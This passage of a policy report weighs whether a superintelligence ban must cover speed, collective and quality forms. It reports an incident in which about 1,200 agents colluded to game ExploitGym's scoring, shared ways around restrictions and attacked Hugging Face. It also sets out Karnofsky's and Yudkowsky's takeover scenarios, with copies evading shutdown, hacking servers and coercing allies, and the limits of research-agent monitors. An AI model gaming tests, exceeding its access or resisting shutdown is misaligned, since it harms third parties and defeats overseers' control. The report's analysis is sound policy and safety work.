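L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas and δ is a constant. The second exponent, φ (phi), describes whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If the number of researchers grows steadily at a rate n, and φ is below 1, the stock of ideas eventually grows at λn ÷ (1 − φ). This is a third of n when λ = 1 and φ = −2, and also when λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.5. Long-run growth data fit both cases equally well, although 10,000 researchers do the work of 10,000 in the first case and of 100 in the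 second.

An exponent estimated from human research may not apply well to AI agents. Copies of one model are likely to duplicate more work than people do, as the 18 identical branch names suggest, but copying an agent's memory saves much of the time people spend explaining things to colleagues. The flaw-hunting test suggests an exponent close to 1, because 45 agents found about as many flaws per token as agents working separately. However, that task consists almost entirely of independent searches, so the exponent could be much lower for research that builds on earlier results.

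### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents would work together. In July 2026 a much larger group formed without anybody organising it, in the episode that Senator Sanders's office cited in support of a ban. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, and their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

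OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimated that about 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages where other agents could read them. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were taking part. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

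At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. They then formed larger projects, in which dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks looked for a general way to fool the test's automatic scoring. One agent became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

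The agents adopted shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work, though they still sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the rest. Others recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had little of their budget left.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of one of these projects. The agents were looking for information about how the scoring worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined, and about 700 agents took part in total. Activity fell sharply on 12 July. By then, many runs had ended, including those of all the central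 coordinators METR had identified, and the attack had produced little useful information about the scoring.

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. One reason is that an agent working alone can't sacrifice its own task and then use what it learned. By this account, the group passes Li and colleagues' test for at least some of the work. However, during the period METR studied, the group never found the general method of fooling the scoring that it was looking for.

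Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They kept working because they assumed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so the answers would probably have counted. The mistaken assumption spread through the same messages the agents used to organise themselves, and hundreds of them spent days on a problem that didn't exist.

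Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the episode with how people improvise communication in disasters. He concludes that a group may coordinate well and still act on false beliefs or exceed its authority. He also describes an earlier case. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names on a programming wiki that had been almost unused for a decade. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

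In both incidents, agents started cooperating without a human plan, and in the July incident the group grew to hundreds and divided up work within days. For a legislator, this means that case B can arise without anyone deciding to build a collective. Training may have contributed to the cooperation, though, since one researcher told the investigators that it had taught the agents to collaborate with others in certain situations. Both incidents also involved the same company's models, so they are not independent evidence that agents in general behave this way.

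The July incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Nobody ran the same number of agents separately for comparison, and METR found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators also used AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long records, and warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Even on a generous reading, the group did one kind of work, at which human hackers also succeed, whereas Bostrom's definition requires superiority across many fields.

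### Could general ability first appear in a network?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills and access to different tools. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system. For example, one agent might be good at reading contracts, another at forecasting demand, and a third might have permission to place orders. Together they could run a purchasing department, which none of them could do alone.

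A developer that tested each agent separately would find nothing unusual. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore propose safeguards for interactions between agents. Agents would trade in controlled markets, more or less closed off from the ordinary economy, with audits, reputation systems and human oversight.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that an intelligence explosion, which usually means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, "is already here". They see it in people working with AI, in groups of agents that multiply and collaborate, and in the reasoning of individual models, which they describe as a debate within a "society of thought". This idea is much broader than Bostrom's collective superintelligence. If one model's reasoning counts as a society, nearly any advanced system is a collective, and the term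 no longer helps a drafter decide whether a rule should apply to one system or to many.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence that large numbers alone don't make a population outperform individual agents. Li and colleagues placed test agents among its more than two million members and had them post tasks ranging from very hard exam questions to counting in sequence. The network did worse than individual leading models on the hard questions. Most posts received no reply, and many replies were generic or ignored the conversation. When agents did respond to a question whose answer was spread across several posts, they often combined the information correctly, so the main problem was that they rarely took part.

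*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes the agents' conversations as parallel monologues and attributes the failure to how the agents connect, since each agent is competent on its own.

These studies are only weak evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, because it is about agents that coordinate. Moltbook's members had no common task and no reason to answer one another, while the OpenAI agents in July shared a goal and could benefit from each other's findings. A network in which agents pay one another for work might be more like the July group than Moltbook.

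The stronger objection is that a network may not stay ahead for long. Kim and colleagues found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could do a task reasonably well, so the network's advantage could disappear as soon as a better model came out. In their web research tests, centralised teams that combined different models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals gained about two points, mostly because of their stronger members.

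Those teams combined general-purpose models of different strengths, whereas Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents that also differ in what they can access. A better model could replace a weaker specialist, but it would still need a bank's agent to move money from an account at that bank, or a hospital's agent to read private patient records. In such work, a network could keep its advantage even after every agent in it had become highly capable.

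## What would make a single system qualitatively superior?

A network of agents may owe its advantage to numbers or wide access, but the system in case C has neither. If it thinks better than the people who tried before it, its advantage is one of quality, meaning that those people would still fail with more time and more colleagues.

### A dog's mind at high speed

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, separates two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind only thinks faster than a human. Vinge imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that four years for the prisoner would be about two minutes for the captors. He expected the prisoner to escape by giving them advice that seemed helpful.

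Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would need more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. He asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result, so the limit he had in mind comes from how the mind works rather than how much time it has.

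This thought experiment is convincing mainly because dogs are such a clear case. A dog can't write down what it learns, and its thousandth year would probably resemble its tenth. People can write, teach and build on earlier work, so whether any mind could be as superior to us as we are to dogs is a separate question.

Bostrom suggested that a machine might have talents every human lacks. Machines could also have more parts than fit in a skull, and developers could edit their software. Bostrom thought better memory was likely too, since people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. A mind that kept 5,000 steps of an argument in view might notice connections that a person working through a few at a time would miss. But a person can write the steps on paper, and the main objection to quality superintelligence starts from that fact.

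### Is quality only speed?

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, this universal machine can carry out any possible computation. A person with enough time and paper can follow the same rules, and could therefore compute anything a superintelligence computes.

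The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, makes a version of this argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He was responding to the suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He replied that if we lack speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch also holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* concludes from this that there can be only one type of person. On this view, humans have already crossed the threshold that Vinge's dog falls short of, and there is no higher one, so quality superintelligence would just be speed superintelligence.

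The objection is right about what is possible in principle, but the practical gap is enormous. The model in the one-chip example needs about 10^11 operations per token. A person doing one operation per second by hand, without sleep or mistakes, would take about 3,200 years to produce one token and about 16 million years to produce a 5,000-token answer.

Deutsch allows the person a computer, which removes the delay. But then the computer does the thinking, and the person may not understand the result. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* compares this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Deutsch had quoted Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The commenter replies that the pencil helped because the important points went back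 into Einstein's own head for further reasoning. In Bostrom's terms, someone who runs a better mind's program has only indirect reach. They get the answer by building the superior system, which a ban would forbid.

Speed is also a poor substitute for judgement when the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, giving 10^50 possible sequences. A mind that searches a million times faster can look only six steps further in the same time. A mind whose judgement narrows the choice to two moves at each step has about 10^15 sequences to try, which a large computer could do. Real mathematicians don't search blindly, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest gain in judgement can be worth more than any available speed-up.

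Deutsch's argument is more convincing about what people can understand than about what they can discover. People may be able to follow any explanation once someone has found it, yet still be very unlikely to find it themselves.

### What repeated attempts can do

The calculation used earlier for 100 separate copies also separates what is unlikely for a system from what is impossible for it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

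1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.001, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63%. As p gets smaller, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as 1/p, and if p is 0, no number of attempts is enough. The table includes the cost at $300 per attempt, the budget in the mathematics test described below.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Cost at $300 each |
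|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about $18,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about $900,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about $900 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about $900 billion |
| 0 | no number is enough | none is enough |

For most practical purposes, a one-in-a-billion chance is the same as none, but it matters to a system that can make hundreds of millions of attempts. Suppose the fleet in case A works on a problem that takes one copy a month at human pace. At 20 times that speed, an attempt takes about a day and a half, so the million copies make about 240 million attempts a year. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the fleet is practically certain to succeed within the year. At one in a billion, it has about a 21% chance. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the fleet thinks better than people do.

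The formula overestimates the value of running copies of one model, because they often fail together. The result also depends heavily on the checker. Suppose p is 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are right, but about 1,000 wrong ones also pass, so about nine in ten accepted answers are wrong. Outside mathematics, checkers are rarely good enough for extra copies to replace a better thinker.

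### Open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) came close to testing the formula on real research. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the checking is about as reliable as any that exists.

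Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. All the models used the same harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts. This harness provided programming tools and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Alone, that difference is weak evidence, because if two equally good models had two successes between them, one model would get both about half the time. The repeat runs are more persuasive, because Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, while each of the other models failed its single attempt at each problem. If those models had had a 50% chance on each attempt, the chance of all eight failing would have been only about 1 in 256.

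Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so the same budget bought Sol nearly twice as many, but the extra thinking didn't close the gap either. This is good evidence that Astra is better at these two problems, but one failure each doesn't show that the other models had no chance. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an observer who noted that both Sol and Fable later proved one of those ten results in an ordinary chat window. The older models could prove it, at least sometimes, once somebody pointed them at the right question, although knowing that a proof exists also makes it easier to find.

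Epoch AI then ran Astra with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

If the chance of success on problem 548 is one in three, at least one of three attempts would succeed 70% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 98% of the time. But a $300 limit would have cut off every successful attempt at the last three problems in the table. The chance that an attempt succeeds therefore depends on how long it can run, and an operator can pay for either longer attempts or more of them.

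All of this took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run, and 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures solved none. For most of those problems, the failures are far from showing that the success rate is zero. A system with a 63% chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37).

Some of the failures may also come more from the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean than from the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

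Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Unless the developer also publishes its failures, readers can't tell whether a total like that reflects a better model or more attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complains of AI results in mathematics generally that "successes are announced and failures are not."

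Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, is the closest of these to case C. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and how small the largest number can be. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. While trying to follow the proof, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural, and he has published a sketch.

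Here a person understood an argument that no person had found in 95 years. This fits Deutsch's view of understanding and gives some support to the idea of superior discovery, but it is not a clear case of a problem beyond any human team. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

### The software around the model

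Equal budgets and a shared harness make models easier to compare, but they don't show how well a model could do in a different harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. The score also depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people who tried the same games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, while it reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

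| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points lower at the maximum reasoning setting in the Standard harness than with no extra reasoning in the other harness. More thinking did not make up for the missing memory features, so by the definition at the start of this section, those features improved the system's quality. They also lowered the cost, from about $26,000 for the 62.7% run to about $19,000 for the 99.9% run.

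OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that the effect is large.

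The model still matters a great deal. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage widely compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. A score on such a test therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and an operator can raise it by changing the harness, without further training.

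At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's games. It learned the games faster than most people do, but people can finish them too. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general ability.

### Several voices in one model

The results so far treat each model as a single thinker. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the best reasoning models get part of their advantage by imitating a group. They compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary versions of the same models on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Another AI model searched the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer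 or one view contradicting another.

After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included questions and answers 34.5 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of perspective 21.3 points more often. The AI judge identified five perspectives in one chemistry solution, including a sceptical checker. The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

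They also tested whether the conversational style helps. Using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, they found one that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this feature in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

In a training experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model received rewards only for correct answers in the right format, yet its output came to include more self-questioning and changes of perspective. Models first trained on dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on single-voice solutions to the same problems. In one comparison, they reached 40% accuracy while the others levelled off at about 18%.

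These experiments used small models on simple tasks, and a person working alone also writes "wait, that can't be right", so such phrases don't show that more than one mind is at work. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no side on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. But their evidence suggests that a single copy can get some of the benefit of a group, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how a system reaches its answers.

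A team of agents still differs from a single reasoning model in one way. Each agent has its own context, and an operator can stop one without stopping the others. The voices in a single model's reasoning share one context, and nobody can run one of them alone. So the test that compares a team with its best member can't work for these voices.

Engineers can move work between a single system and a team by having one copy argue with itself or by giving each side of the argument to a different agent. The Erdős harness allowed each agent to delegate work to subagents, so even its "single" attempts may have been made by small teams. In 1993, Vinge thought that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", made of many cooperating parts, some of them very capable by themselves. A test that excluded such a system because it had many parts, or counted it as an ordinary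 team because each part was unremarkable, would not account for what the whole system could do.

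## Must a ban cover all three forms?

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. Speed suits long chains of steps, a collective suits work that divides into parts, and quality suits problems people can't solve however long they try. Their indirect reach is the same, because each could in time build the other two. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do about 190 years of thinking in a week and use it to design a better mind. A collective could divide the same research among its members. A quality superintelligence could design faster chips and run many copies of itself.

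This is an argument against partial bans. Suppose a law forbids quality superintelligence but permits the million fast copies in case A. The copies can do AI research, which may produce the forbidden system, so the law might only delay it.

Put like that, the argument proves too much. If people can build a superintelligence at all, they have the same indirect reach as the three forms, and a ban would have to cover human researchers too. A permitted system is a more worrying route than a human team only if it gets there faster or with less chance of anybody stopping it. Four things have to be true:

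- The law and the operator let the system do AI research.
- The system has enough hardware to run experiments and train a successor.
- The research succeeds before anybody intervenes.
- The people overseeing the work fail to notice where it is heading, or fail to stop it.

A law that reliably removed one of these could permit one form without opening the way to the others.

Within limits, an operator can turn a speed superintelligence into a collective one, or the reverse, by running the same chips differently, with no new research. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can, since it can do the parts of a job one after another and loses less time to communication. A ban on only one of these two forms would therefore be easy to get around. The four conditions matter mainly for the step from either form to quality superintelligence.

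### Permission to do AI research

In 2026 the leading companies let their systems do AI research and published figures on how much the systems did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes an index that Anthropic introduced in September. The index rates work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where a system finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL4 the model "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

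Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach AL5 in any of the areas measured. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

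The 26% figure is rough because Claude did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the rise.

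Neither company's agents yet supply many of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but only began to work well after the agent suggested a change. Several researchers said that agents lack "research taste", while another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

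The permission exists, and it covers engineering more than deciding what to try. A ban on the finished superintelligence would not withdraw it, because an agent that monitors a training run or repairs a data pipeline does the same work whether the resulting model is above or below the ceiling.

### Hardware

Under the one-chip assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need only about 300 H100s, or perhaps 3,000 if each agent keeps a long record of its work. Experiments need far more computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments.

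Better algorithms may also need more hardware before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a company gets out of a given amount of computation, and T is the computation used in training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. Real progress is less rigid than this example, but there is evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. Even a million tireless researchers might run out of useful things to try if their stock of chips were fixed.

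However, a law that permits case A also permits the hardware to run the copies, which would be about 200,000 H100s, twice the size of the cluster in Dean's estimate of a 2024 training run. Anyone lawfully running the copies would have enough hardware to train a successor just by pausing some of them.

### Time

Bostrom expressed the pace of improvement as "optimisation power" (effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (difficulty). After a point he called crossover, most of the effort would come from the system itself. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of how little a system can speed up its own improvement before that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, its next improvements would come 1.0005 times as fast.

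Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is in AI research. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to the company's research effort, and that effort finds better algorithms. The process accelerates without any extra people or chips if:

return to research × gain in effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The middle term, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point, must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

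The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. To meet it, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

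The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such gains. But the gain per point seems to be rising.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% gain would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. "Not yet" is a reasonable conclusion from these numbers, but the gap between the gain and the threshold is smaller than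 the uncertainty in the estimates.

A newer study found faster progress. According to the podcast host Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

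*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by the policy writer Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, mentions sceptics who think the growth comes from spending on computing power, which has risen even faster. METR considered that explanation and rejected it. The two results are compatible because feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress.

METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, which fits a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues call narrow acceleration. Models might improve very quickly at work with checkable results, such as optimising code, while their wider abilities grew no faster than before. Permitted AI researchers might then first produce a system that is far better than people at mathematics and software but ordinary in other areas. It would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though it could still be dangerous.

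Even very fast researchers have to wait for each new training run, unless they find improvements that need no training, such as a better harness.

A permitted form may still be harmful even if the feedback stays weak. The threshold concerns progress that accelerates with no new inputs, but AI companies add staff and chips every year. Weak feedback would give regulators more time to react, but a permitted form could still lead to a banned one. Regulators also may not be able to tell whether the feedback is weak. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

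### Oversight

Anthropic uses an automatic monitor to check every action its research agents propose before it takes place. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, and nothing in the published description suggests that they could detect when thousands of ordinary research tasks together produce a forbidden system. The people in charge of the research would have to judge whether this was happening. The July attack on Hugging Face also shows that a company can lose track of its own agents for days.

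For now, human involvement still slows AI agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* describes an Anthropic study in which agents working directly with employees spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Decoder reports that checking code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This involvement is good for control, but the delay also gives every competitor a reason to cut the checking.

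### The case that numbers alone are dangerous

In 2022 the philanthropist and blogger Holden Karnofsky argued that AI would not have to be smarter than people to defeat them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, estimates how many copies a company could run of the first system able to do any remote worker's job. He assumed that training the system would take 10^30 FLOP and running one copy 10^14 FLOP/s, so the training hardware could supply 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. That would be enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

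Karnofsky assumes that each copy uses 100 times as much computation as in the one-chip example, but he also assumes a training run far larger than those of 2024. By the one-chip method, the 100,000 H100s in Dean's estimate could run about 3 million copies for a year, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects clusters in about 2027 to support millions of fast copies, equivalent to at least 10 million at normal speed. Karnofsky's total looks high for the first such system, but not for the whole industry a few years later.

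He then asks what so many capable minds could do if they worked together against humanity. They could earn money, rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies of themselves on it. They could recruit human allies with payments or threats, and have those allies buy property where the servers would be safe from shutdown. They wouldn't need bodies, because allies and hijacked robots could act for them. He doubts that competition between companies would help, since systems from different companies might side with each other.

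The exponent from the section on populations matters less for stealing money and breaking into servers than for research. With an exponent of 0.5, 300 million copies do only about 17,000 times as much research as one copy. But theft and hacking divide well, so output could grow almost in proportion to the number of copies.

Karnofsky also considers what happens if people deliberately run very few such systems. Anyone could still rent a large amount of computing power, a situation he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system that broke into enough servers could copy itself onto them. Limiting how many copies a company may run would therefore not be enough while plenty of other hardware was within reach.

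The argument's weak point is its premise that the systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do so. Karnofsky sets aside why they would. A million copies with no such aim are a large workforce, so greater numbers worsen an existing danger but don't create one. But copies of one model would probably share any flaw in its aims, so an operator couldn't count on good copies to outvote bad ones.

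In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute support the premise by arguing that nobody can choose what an AI system ends up wanting, because developers grow these systems through training and do not design their goals piece by piece. They count speed, copying and better thinking as separate advantages of machines over brains, and expect one system to have all three. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and uses many copies of itself to gain money and influence before it becomes vastly smarter than people.

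If the argument about goals is right, which form arrives first matters little. The argument is strongest for systems whose reasoning people can't check. Developers may be able to catch a bad goal in a human-level system by reading its work and testing it many times, and much of the case for permitting some forms depends on this.

### The case for permitting some forms

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superhuman ability does not have to come in the form of an agent. He described a future of many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. One might translate documents, another design a chip, and a third check the design for errors. Together they could outperform people in every field, including the development of new services, but the collection need not have goals of its own or act as one agent.

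On this view, even case C could be acceptable if the system answered its question and then stopped. Drexler accepted that people might also build general agents with broad goals, but thought they could get the same abilities without them.

Companies in 2026 sell agents anyway, because customers want systems that can complete a whole job. The agents in the July incident also started out separate, with one task each, and still formed a group. Drexler had considered such collusion and thought developers could prevent it by using different kinds of system and restricting communication between them. Nearly all the July agents ran one model, and they could message each other, so the incident shows what can happen without his precautions but gives little evidence about whether they would work. His services also include AI development, so they have the same indirect reach as the other forms. In his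 account, they stay safe because people decide what to build next.

Others accept agents but want people to stay in charge of them. Ball wants laws against letting AI control the development of its successors. He regards using AI to help make better AI as normal for a technology, and fears that a campaign against both would hold back fields such as medicine. He works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity.

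Supporters of this approach can also argue that copies of a human-level AI could do safety research, such as searching for flaws in a new model, on a scale that people can't match. If one copy proved trustworthy in testing, the operator could duplicate it to do more of this work.

How much of the work goes into safety depends on the operator. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety. Of the research computing that AI agents directed, the share was about 12%. The company says these shares understate the effort because safety research usually needs less computing than training does. Even so, agents that can find a flaw in a model can usually also help make the next one more capable. A law that permitted safety research would have to specify what the agents may do with their results.

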